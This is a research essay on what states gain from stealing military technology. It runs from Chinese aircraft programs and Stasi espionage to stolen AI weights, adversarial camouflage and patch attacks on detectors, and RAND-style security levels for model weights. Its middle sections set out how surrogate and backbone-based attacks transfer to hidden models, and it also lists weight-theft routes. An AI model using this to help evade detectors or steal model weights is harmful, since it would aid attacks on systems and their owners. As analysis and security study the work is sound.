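Their main test compares two rising powers. Britain's battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had only a decade or so of experience with modern warships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had similar hit rates, 2.45% of shells for the British and 2.3% for the Germans. China had far more money, foreign investment and stolen data than Germany had when it set out to match the F-22. If copying had become easier, China should have done at least as well as Germany, but its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017 after about 20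 years, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. The J-20 was also easier to detect from the sides and rear, and it lacked the engine its designers had planned. China had trouble even with older designs, such as the Russian Su-27. The engines in its copy at one point needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, against 400 for the original.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gilli and Gilli put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20%, but the prices they quote ($100 to $120 million against $143 million) imply a saving of 16 to 30%. They also say some 50 terabytes of stolen data contained the designs and blueprints of US stealth fighters, but the NSA gave that total for the whole Byzantine Hades campaign, and no public evidence shows that China had anything close to a complete F-22 design. The J-20 program began in the late 1990s, years before the known intrusions, so its length doesn't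 show how much time the thefts saved.

Robert Farley disputed the conclusion, objecting that China trails only the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread remarkably slowly for a technology whose scientific basis dates from the nineteenth century. Both points can be true. Gilli and Gilli also criticize Michael Horowitz, who had warned that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make weapons "lootable", and the two sides continued the dispute in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but accepts that advanced technology is hard to copy.

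Gilli and Gilli limit their claim to copying. They acknowledge that countermeasures can be very effective but leave them aside, because a country that wants to project power needs its own aircraft carriers and fighters. An enemy that only has to survive an American attack doesn't need them.

### What the Y-20, J-20 and FC-31 may owe to stolen data

The evidence is strongest for the Y-20, a Chinese military transport that looks much like the C-17. Su Bin possessed stolen C-17 files by February 2010. The Y-20 first flew about three years later, in January 2013, and entered service in 2016. But China had started the program by about 2007, and Ukraine's Antonov design bureau reportedly helped with it, so the basic layout probably came before the theft. The resemblance proves little on its own, because any jet that carries heavy vehicles into short airfields is likely to have a high wing, a tall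 tail and a rear ramp.

Stolen files could still have helped with the detailed engineering. Su had pointed the hacker to test files, and test reports record part of what engineers learn by trial and error. But no public account, including Kidwell's, identifies a part of the Y-20 that came from the stolen files, and the aircraft flew for years on Russian engines.

The J-20 first flew in January 2011, about four years after intruders first reached F-35 data and nine months after the hacker sent Su the F-22 launcher presentation. Nine months is far too short for the presentation to have influenced the prototype's main design, though later versions could have used it. The J-20 has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which neither American fighter has. The Washington Free Beacon linked the J-20 to the stolen data, which is plausible for sensors or heat treatment, but no published document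 traces a particular J-20 part to a stolen file.

The FC-31 looks more like the F-35, but has two engines instead of one. Its manufacturer, Shenyang, first flew it in October 2012 without an order from the air force. China later developed it into the J-35, which took off from the aircraft carrier Fujian in 2025. If F-35 data from 2007 helped, China took about five years to fly a prototype and 18 to fly a fighter from a carrier. Kendall said the thefts cut the cost and lead time of rivals' designs, which suggests that rivals benefited in general, but he didn't name an aircraft.

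Engines were the most persistent problem. Sirrs, in *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, expected engines, weapons and sensors to hold China back, as they had held back Argentina, Egypt and India. But J-20s appeared with Chinese engines at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, and by the mid-2020s China had more than 200 of the fighters. The barriers that Gilli and Gilli describe delayed China for many years but were not permanent.

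### What East Germany gained

The time a theft saved can't be measured from a single aircraft program, because nobody knows how the program would have gone without it. There is better evidence for civilian industry. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, to estimate that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage.

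The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged each item its informants delivered, with the date, source and keywords. The surviving database lists 189,725 scientific and technical items. In Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the study, they used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries and compared the inflow with total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Their main equation is, in simplified form:

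change in gap over the next 3 years = ρ × (items received in the past 3 years ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (current gap) + industry and year effects

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The patent gap is a proxy for each side's own research, and the industry and year effects remove differences that are constant within an industry or shared by all industries in a given year. A negative ρ means that more stolen information was associated with a shrinking gap. The estimate was ρ = −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. A typical increase in the inflow, 1.4 items per million euros of output, reduced the West-to-East productivity ratio by about 7% over three years. With annual data the estimate was −0.031, so much of the benefit seems to have arrived fairly soon.

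Informants might have delivered more from industries where the East was about to catch up anyway. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson used only informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and then separately used the times when informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. As they expected, espionage also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies.

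The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The 2017 version put the average gap at 189% in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, a change of only about 2% in the ratio of East to West. The published figure is several times that. Electronics gained much more, with a gap of 416% that would otherwise have been 562%. The study did not cover the aerospace industry or the military. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* also cautions that East Germany's planned economy, the trade embargo and the spying methods of the time limit how far the results apply to other countries.

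Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items. Industries that were already close to the West German level gained most, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. This suggests that China can get more out of a stolen file today than in the 1990s, because its industry is much nearer the frontier.

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. Meyersson calls it "a way to keep up" rather than to lead, according to OODA Loop. For example, when East Germany was trying to make a 1-megabit memory chip, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and informants delivered a chip and manufacturing information between May and September 1988. Delivery took less than two years, but the historian Kristie Macrakis says espionage reached its limits when East Germany turned to advanced chips, which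 needed far greater resources.

### Software runs as soon as someone copies it

A software exploit, code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer, can be used without manufacturing anything. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools that it had apparently taken from the NSA. It published the main collection on April 14, 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. Four weeks later, on May 12, the WannaCry ransomware began spreading around the world using one of the tools, EternalBlue. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack.

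Chinese groups had such tools earlier. Symantec's *Buckeye* traced a variant of one NSA tool to an attack in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, more than a year before the main release. The group behind the attack, Buckeye, used its own exploit to deliver the tool and had an improved version by September. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack, though it could also have obtained the tool from an unsecured server or an insider. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

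Another Chinese group, APT31, copied an exploit that the NSA had by 2013. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) dates the core of the copy to October 2014 and found that the group had used it since at least 2015, so the copy was probably ready within two years of the original. Lockheed Martin's security team reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Nobody publicly connected the copy with the NSA's version until 2021, more than six years after its core was built.

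An insider can sell hacking tools directly. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the US defense contractor L3Harris. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes how he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* dates the thefts to 2022 through 2025. His employer lost $35 million. Williams's contracts with the broker also included periodic payments for follow-on support, so even a buyer of finished software expected to need help from someone who knew it.

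No official has said where the eight components ended up. One suspected link is to Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. According to Cybersecurity Help's *New Coruna iOS exploit kit deployed in espionage and crypto theft campaigns*, Google saw a surveillance vendor's customer using the kit in early 2025, and attackers were using it against Ukrainians by that summer. The article also lists a suspected Russian espionage group and a Chinese crime gang as users. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). The idea that Williams sold it is speculation.

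| Stolen material | In the thief's hands by | Possible or known benefit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar documents (Tolkachev) | January 1979 | US Air Force changes its plans by December 1979 | up to 11 months |
| C-17 files | February 2010 | Y-20 flies in January 2013, if the files helped | about 3 years |
| F-35 data | 2007 | FC-31 flies in October 2012, if the data helped | about 5 years |
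| East German chip technology | May to September 1988 | no successful mass production | none |
| NSA exploit copied by APT31 | October 2014 | in use by 2015 | about a year or less |
| NSA tools from the Shadow Brokers | April 14, 2017 | WannaCry, May 12, 2017 | 4 weeks |

The aircraft dates are for first flights, not entry into service, and the thief's engineers may have learned something useful from the drawings much earlier. But the difference between weeks and years is too large for the choice of dates to explain.

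### Copying a stolen AI model

Model weights are closer to an exploit than to a jet engine, because whoever copies the file gets the result of training without repeating the work or even understanding it. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In a sense, training does write such knowledge down, because the weights store the result of a very large number of small corrections. The hardware need not be an obstacle either. The Russian Molniya ran on a civilian module, and cheap drones consist largely of commercial parts. Horowitz's word "lootable" fits these drones better than it fits the J-20.

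But a stolen model may not do exactly what the thief needs. Ukraine's detectors are trained to find Russian equipment from the air, while Russia needs to find Ukrainian equipment. Both armies use many Soviet-designed tanks, so a stolen detector would recognize some useful targets but also flag Russia's own vehicles. Russia could retrain it on its own drone footage, in which case the theft would save labor and perhaps improve accuracy without giving Russia a new ability. A stolen planning tool would be even less useful, because much of its value comes from the intelligence feeds and military databases connected to it, and capable language models are already free to download.

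Sensors and integration cause a different kind of delay. A model built to read one radar's echoes may be far less accurate with another's. Gilli and Gilli expect that using AI in weapons will require investment in many disciplines and a great deal of trial and error, and that growing autonomy will make imitation harder. They make a similar argument about advanced drones in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (War on the Rocks), noting that tiny flaws can expose an aircraft to countermeasures. This argument is persuasive for a stealthy drone or a missile seeker, but much less so for a small attack drone that only has to work once.

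A reasonable guess is that a competent thief could run a stolen drone detector within days and field a retrained version within a few months, while copying a model that depends on a special sensor could take years, because the thief would have to copy the sensor too. The copy would also start to become outdated immediately. Buckeye improved its stolen tool in under six months, so thieves can develop what they take, but only if they have skilled people.

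### Defeating a stolen AI model

A thief who only wants to defeat the model avoids most of these obstacles, including the barriers to building an aircraft that Gilli and Gilli describe. The thief doesn't need to build the drone or match its electronics, and can test thousands of camouflage patterns against the stolen weights on ordinary computers before painting any trucks. The skills are common in universities, and a first camouflage design might take days or weeks.

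Putting the pattern into use takes longer. An army has to make nets or paint, test them in real light and weather, and get them to every vehicle, which could take months. Meanwhile the owner may retrain the model, perhaps without knowing about the theft, and the pattern may stop working. Zhang and colleagues' objection also still applies, since smoke, decoys and ordinary netting may work nearly as well without any stolen file. But the thief could at least use the weights to decide which of those cheap methods to choose.

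Retraining helps only the systems that receive the new version. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, but the attack still spread through computers that nobody had updated. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had fixed each flaw used by the Coruna kit before Google saw the kit use it, but older iPhones remained exposed. An armed force with thousands of drones in storage or at the front will probably also have some running old versions.

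The thief may also wait. A camouflage pattern used widely in peacetime would show up in the owner's test footage, and the owner might then build a new model. A state that expects a war could instead test the pattern in secret and save it for the opening weeks. Until then, the owner would see no drop in the system's performance to suggest a theft.

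## What does an attacker gain from the training data, the architecture or the weights?

Stealing a detector's weights lets a state test camouflage on the real model instead of a surrogate. The theft's value depends on how much worse the surrogate works. Several experiments since 2025 have measured this by building the same attack repeatedly and giving the attacker less knowledge each time.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

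The simplest possible detector multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and reports a tank if the total is above zero:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, such as pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. An attacker who wants to hide a tank has to bring the score down to zero while changing x as little as possible.

Adding a change d to the input changes the score by w·d, which equals ||w|| × ||d|| × cos θ. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), and θ is the angle between d and w. A change of a given size lowers the score most when it points exactly against w. The smallest change that flips the decision is therefore

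|score| / ||w||

For a tank with a score of 2 and weights of length 4, that is 0.5, and no cleverer attack can do better.

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate and use its weights as the direction instead. They will lie at some angle θ to the true ones, so only part of each step counts, and the change has to be

|score| / (||w|| cos θ)

| Direction of the change | cos θ | Change needed |
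|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good surrogate | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| Poor surrogate | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average of four poor surrogates with unrelated errors | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Random direction, with 10,000 inputs | about 0.01 | about 50 |

The last row shows why random noise rarely fools a model. With n inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n to the true weights, so even a poor surrogate is far better than guessing. The fourth row shows the benefit of training several surrogates. If k surrogates each have a cosine of c and their errors are unrelated, their average has a cosine of c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/k), because the errors partly cancel. Errors that all the surrogates share do not cancel.

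A small loss of accuracy can still decide whether the attack works. If the attacker can change the input by at most 0.6, an attack using the true weights lowers the score by 2.4 and hides the tank. An attack using the good surrogate lowers it by only 1.92, and the detector still finds the tank. The attacker wouldn't know this in advance, because the tank's true score is also secret.

Real detectors have many layers, so the best direction differs from image to image and the attacker has to recompute it at each step. The angle between the two models' gradients still affects how well an attack transfers. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested a defense that adjusts a public model until its gradients point in different directions from those of a private one. Attacks built on the public model then worked less well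 on the private one, although an attacker who trained more models in the same way could regain much of the lost effectiveness.

### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

Researchers had shown by 2017 that attacks built on a surrogate model could fool another model whose weights the attacker had never seen. Newer work distinguishes more carefully between the kinds of knowledge an attacker might have. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) studied systems that find drones by their radio signals in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*. The receiver turns the signals into a picture of frequency against time, and an ordinary image detector draws a box around each drone's transmissions.

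Researchers recorded four types of drone and trained five detectors, four YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, on 40% of the recordings. They trained surrogate models on a different 40%. The attack added a radio signal, with at most about a tenth of the power of the drone's own, meant to hide one type of drone while the detector still found the others.

The table gives the results for one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds a type of target without false alarms. The averages are simple means over the five detectors.

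| What the attacker had | Average precision, mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Random noise only | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| The detector's weights | 0.03 | 0–0.08 |
| Similar data, the right architecture | 0.49 | 0.35–0.62 |
| Similar data, all five architectures together | 0.35 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Similar data, the four wrong architectures | 0.52 | 0.33–0.64 |

Attacks built with the detector's weights made the drone almost invisible to it, while attacks built on surrogate models roughly halved its performance. Knowing the architecture helped very little. A single surrogate with the detector's architecture did about as well as four with different architectures, and against one detector, YOLOv9, the four did better. The best attack without the weights used all five architectures at once, as the averaging in the linear example would suggest.

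This experiment probably overstates how well an attacker can do without the weights. The surrogates were trained on recordings that the same team made with the same equipment, so every attacker in the table had excellent data, and the results don't show how an attacker without it would do. The results also varied by drone. Even against an attacker with all five architectures, two of the five detectors still detected the Mavic Pro with an average precision of 0.90 or more.

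Gazit and colleagues also transmitted the five-architecture signal through the air. The detectors missed less than 10% of the Mavic 2 Zoom's signals without the attack and between 72% and 100% with it. But the drones were idling in an office 3 to 7 meters from the antenna, much closer than a drone approaching a military base would usually be.

### When the architecture gives away most of the weights

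The architecture is worth much more to a thief if the developer started from a public model. Few developers train an image model from scratch. Most download a **backbone**, the large part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, and adapt it to their own task, much as ChatBIT was adapted from LLaMA. All five drone detectors above began as public models, so a thief who knew which ones could download the same starting weights.

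Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much this helps. They adapted 21 public backbones to four image classification tasks, which gave 352 models, and attacked each with surrogates built on the same backbone. Some surrogates matched the target's training data and method, and others differed in one or more respects, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons.

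The attack weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had retrained the whole network or only the last layers. Not knowing the training data had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of layers added on top had the smallest. All of these attackers already had the right backbone, so the ranking is weak evidence about attackers who have to guess it.

They then tried a simpler attack that used only the public backbone and no information about the task. It altered an image to make the backbone's list of features as different as possible from the original's. This beat almost all the surrogates and came close to an attack with the full weights. In a separate test, the backbone's weights alone were at least as useful as knowing everything about the training except the weights.

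The comparison with attackers who query the model is less convincing. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed them only ten queries per image, though they note that such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000. The tasks were also fairly easy, such as telling pet breeds apart, and none involved finding small objects from the air.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports the same pattern in a harder setting, attacks on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The robot completed 33% to 41% of its tasks, depending on the method, when the patches were built on OpenVLA's public ancestor. It completed 44% to 45% when they were built on a model that shared OpenVLA's language component but not its vision component. Patches built on a more distant model were little more effective than random ones. An attacker who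 wants to fool a model through its camera mainly needs the part that processes images.

A defender could therefore treat the name of the backbone as a secret. That may be hard for a contractor whose engineers publish papers, and an insider could easily remember the name, since it takes up one line in a configuration file.

### What the training data adds

Someone who steals the training data can train a surrogate model on the same images the target learned from. How much this improves an attack depends on how much the stolen data differs from what the attacker could get otherwise.

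*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that attackers gained little from knowing the training data or method of detectors that decide whether an AI system generated an image. An attacker who knew neither could still alter images so that accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The detectors all relied on how closely an image generator could reproduce the picture, so an attack on that clue worked against all of them. An attacker with the weights could bring accuracy down to nearly zero.

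*RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors for the same task, built on more varied foundations, and got a very different result. An attack built on one detector worked well only on detectors from the same family of architectures, and each attack had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one detector. Secrecy seems to protect a model much better when its design is unusual, and a military detector built from standard parts would not have that advantage.

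The closest military example is *SAIPAS* (2025), which trained five recognition models on the same public collection of US Air Force radar images from the 1990s. The images show ten types of target, including T-72 tanks. The attack placed four small metal reflectors around a vehicle so that their echoes confused the model. When a computer used the model's weights to choose the reflectors' positions, the model mislabeled 69% of the images it had previously recognized correctly, compared with 7% when the positions were random.

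All five models were trained on the same data, so the experiment shows what an attacker with the data but the wrong architecture could do. Positions worked out on AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, fooled another model, AlexNet, 77% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Success rates were considerably lower for other pairings, and most attacks on one model failed.

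The radar's viewing angle mattered too. An attacker who knew it to within 45 degrees fooled the model 47% of the time with one reflector, and knowing it exactly raised the rate to as much as 99%. Stealing a flight plan could therefore help as much as stealing the model. These results come from simulations that ignored shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. On a real truck, the crew would also have to move the reflectors whenever it turned.

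An approximate dataset may be good enough for building the attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), researchers built the same attack with two public image collections, and it succeeded 69% of the time with one and 65% with the other. The choice of surrogate models mattered more. But using the wrong type of image can weaken an attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that attacks built on low-resolution photographs usually perform badly on the high-resolution images that self-driving cars use. An enemy with only ground-level photographs of tanks would have a similar problem attacking a system that uses aerial video.

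These experiments measure only how often an attack succeeds, so they leave out the gaps in the training data that a thief could exploit. If few frames show tanks under snow, the thief can plan to move tanks in winter. Stolen test results are even more useful, because they show directly where the detector fails.

### Knowing whether an attack will work

The weights are worth more to a commander than average success rates suggest, because the commander has to decide whether to trust a particular pattern. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier work which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given altered image would fool a model that the attacker couldn't examine. An attacker with only a surrogate might have a pattern that works half the time, without being able to tell when it will work. An attacker with the weights can test the pattern on the model itself before painting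 it on a truck.

Querying a model can replace stealing it. An enemy can rarely query a weapon's model freely while the other side still holds the weapon, however, because the outputs go to that side's operators and each test would require driving a real vehicle past the weapon.

### Do attacks survive the next version?

How quickly a stolen model goes out of date depends on how much its owner changes in the next one. The smallest change is to retrain the same design on similar data. Training starts from random numbers, so the new weights differ even if nothing else does.

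Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on Magika, a Google model that identifies file types and helps Gmail send attachments to the right malware scanner. Attacks built on the exact weights succeeded about 90% of the time. Retraining the model from a different random start helped, but attacks that changed ten bytes of a file still succeeded 35% of the time without any further effort.

The attackers recovered most of the loss by training their own versions and building attacks that fooled all of them at once. A thief who had collected several versions of the same detector could do something similar, because whatever those versions have in common is likely to be in the next one too.

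When the defender also secretly changed the model's design so that it read different parts of each file, the attack success rate fell further. But attackers who trained as many as 4,096 variants brought it back above 90%.

The strongest defense scrambled the input with a secret key before the model processed it. An attacker who trained 512 models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. Google now uses this defense in Gmail. Like encrypted weights, it would be a poor fit for a drone, because the drone has to carry the key. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that it would work as well on tasks with subtler patterns, which probably include recognizing a half-hidden tank.

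Fine-tuning an existing model can protect even less than training a new one. When Arakelyan and colleagues retrained only the last layers, attacks built on surrogate models worked almost as well as attacks built with the target's weights. Retraining every layer made the surrogate attacks much weaker, but the attack that used only the public backbone still worked well. If an army updates a detector with a few thousand new frames each month, the detector may therefore keep most of the weaknesses a thief already knows about.

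Changing a model's architecture gives the most protection against attacks built for another model when the change replaces the backbone. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack built for one detector cut the accuracy of a different type of model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5 out of 100. The attack carried over much less clearly to models of the same type as the original detector but with a different backbone.

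Switching to another family of detectors also helped protect pedestrian detectors from patches in *AdvSerial* (2026). A patch built on YOLOv5 fooled YOLOv2 87% of the time, but patches built on YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. The direction of the switch also mattered. Patches built on D-DETR, a detector based on the newer transformer design, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches built on YOLO models fooled D-DETR 16% to 62% of the time.

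Other results are worse for a defender. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches transferred in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) camouflaged whole vehicles rather than adding a patch, in street scenes and overhead images. Camouflage built on two detectors cut the average precision of others by at least 47%. A full covering gives the attacker more surface to alter, which may explain part of the difference.

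Hardening a detector could make a stolen copy more useful for attacking its successor. Developers often harden models with **adversarial training**, which adds altered images to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks built on models trained this way carry over better to other models, including ones with a different architecture.

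These rates also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common practice of building attacks on a single ordinary model can overestimate how well they carry over to other models. Some high rates come from a lucky choice of this surrogate model, and an enemy would have to choose one without seeing the results.

### From the computer to the field

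Most of these attacks were carried out only on a computer. In the field, a printer cannot reproduce every color, the light changes, and the camera may be too high to pick up fine detail. Two 2026 studies of aerial images show how much effectiveness an attack can lose, even when the attacker has the weights.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. When they digitally pasted patches into aerial images, a designed patch on the roof cut mean average precision from 56% to 6%, and strips around the car cut it to about 7%. But a random roof patch cut it to 20%, so by this measure almost three-quarters of the roof patch's effect came from covering the roof with anything. The design made more difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the designed patch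 and 29% with the random one.

They then printed the patches and filmed three cars from about 40 meters above a street and from a drone about 60 meters above a car park. On the street, the roof patch reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. The strips had lowered confidence most in computer tests, but in the two street tests they reduced it only to 43% and 75% of normal. The roof patch also left confidence at about 75% in one car park test. The detector can still find a car when its confidence is reduced.

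Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their roof decals from the start to colors that a particular printer could produce and details that an overhead camera could pick up. In simulation, the decals' success rate exceeded that of an ordinary decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points across four detectors, and by under 2 points on the one detector whose weights the attacker had.

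The same decals worked much better against some models that mark a vehicle's exact outline. One of these, DeepLabv3, failed 49 to 60 points more often, although the attacker had never used its weights. SegFormer-B0, whose weights the attacker had, failed only 10 to 13 points more often. Some models are much easier to fool than others, and in this case that mattered more than stealing the weights would have.

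Shrestha and colleagues also found that the decals were weak because one pattern had to work for every vehicle and viewing angle. Such a pattern removed an average of 3% to 6.5% of the vehicle's outline outside the decal, compared with 47% for a pattern made for a single image. The attacker had the weights in both cases, so the shortfall came from the harder task. A truck crew would need the general pattern because it cannot repaint the truck for each passing drone.

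Their printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test was small. It showed only that the true success rate was probably below 13.3%, which is consistent with the 12.1% that the simulation predicted. They note that printed patches on and near cars did fool an overhead detector in an earlier study. The field evidence is mixed, and some of the failures may come from design flaws that a well-funded army could fix.

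How much combining sensors reduces the risk depends on which sensors are combined. Infrared and ordinary cameras both produce images of the vehicle's surface, and one patch can affect both. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), patches designed using one detector that combines the two kinds of image fooled others 59% to 91% of the time. Adversarial training, the best of three defenses tested, cut the patches' success rate from 78% to 52%. A second camera therefore doesn't guarantee protection, though these figures don't show how much it helps compared with one camera.

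Radar should be a more useful addition, because paint barely changes a radar echo and the reflectors in *SAIPAS* would do little to hide a truck from a camera. An enemy would need two disguises that work at the same time without weakening each other. A thief who stole only the camera's model would have to design the radar disguise using a surrogate model.

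## What would it take to keep these parts from a determined state?

A military benefits from protecting some parts of its AI even if others leak. The most detailed public plans for this protection come from research on commercial AI, especially large language models. Many of the measures would suit a planning tool in a guarded building, but few would suit a small detector on a drone.

### Five levels of protection

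*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These include unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten copies on less secure machines, tampering with a supplier's equipment, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some need only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device. A developer has to cover all nine categories, because strong passwords don't help against an engineer who takes a bribe.

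The researchers then described five kinds of attacker and, for each, a security level (SL) that should stop it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 | standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | weights only on servers, good practice everywhere |
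| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million | few people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | leading states' routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | the most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | no outside network, protection equal to Top Secret, eight layers |

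SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, who have more access than outside criminals but far less money. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places, cuts the number of people who can reach them, and gives users access only through software that runs the model without letting them copy it. SL3 is designed for criminals and disgruntled employees, and one part of it is NIST Special Publication 800-171, the standard the Pentagon usually requires of contractors that hold controlled unclassified information.

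At SL4 the developer assumes that a state knows of software flaws nobody else has found. At the most important points it relies on hardware instead of software, for example to cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. **Confidential computing** keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies, and the developer vets its investors.

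At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and only the developer or an extremely reliable supplier provides the hardware and software. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

Even SL4 and SL5 are designed to stop only most attacks. A leading state can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so a developer targeted by several of them may still lose its weights.

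The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, which others called unnecessary or impractical. There is little public evidence to settle these disputes. The national security experts said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

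### Why small models are harder to lock in

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the first detailed plan for SL5, proposes keeping the weights in an "enclave", a group of computers inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave the enclave, so a thief who defeated every other defense still couldn't get the whole model out in a reasonable time.

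If the weights take up S bytes and the owner wants a theft to take at least T seconds, the enclave can release at most S/T bytes per second. For a planning tool with 1 terabyte of weights and a one-year delay, that is about 32 kilobytes per second. The tool could still output around 5,000 words per second, far more than its users could read.

At that rate, however, a thief could take a 6-megabyte drone detector in about three minutes and a 140-megabyte one in about 75 minutes. To keep the smaller detector from being stolen this way for a year, the owner would have to limit the outflow to about 1.5 bits per second, or one typed character every five seconds, which is too slow for anyone to work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and that other models need different controls. For small detectors, those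 controls are mostly searching people at the door, banning personal devices and requiring two people to make any copy.

These measures also stop protecting the parts once the drone takes off. Under the proposed standard, AI chips would resist tampering and might erase sensitive data when someone opens them. But commercial AI chipmakers generally don't plan for physical attacks, and an enemy who captures a drone has plenty of time to take its chip apart. More secure chips might protect an expensive missile, but they are unlikely to be worth the cost on a cheap attack drone.

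### Protecting a large model

A planning tool at a headquarters is a much better candidate for SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that only runs finished models and does no training. Its design uses strict separation between parts, links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proof that key components work as intended. The researchers think someone could build one today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than the 2024 judgment on SL5. The narrower task may explain the difference, because a building that only runs models needs fewer people than a research laboratory and uses software that changes less. But this is a proposed design, and the researchers recommend detailed engineering and a prototype as the next steps.

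Such a building would have little connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted access. Those limits might suit a national command center, but a brigade that moves every few hours would need a different arrangement.

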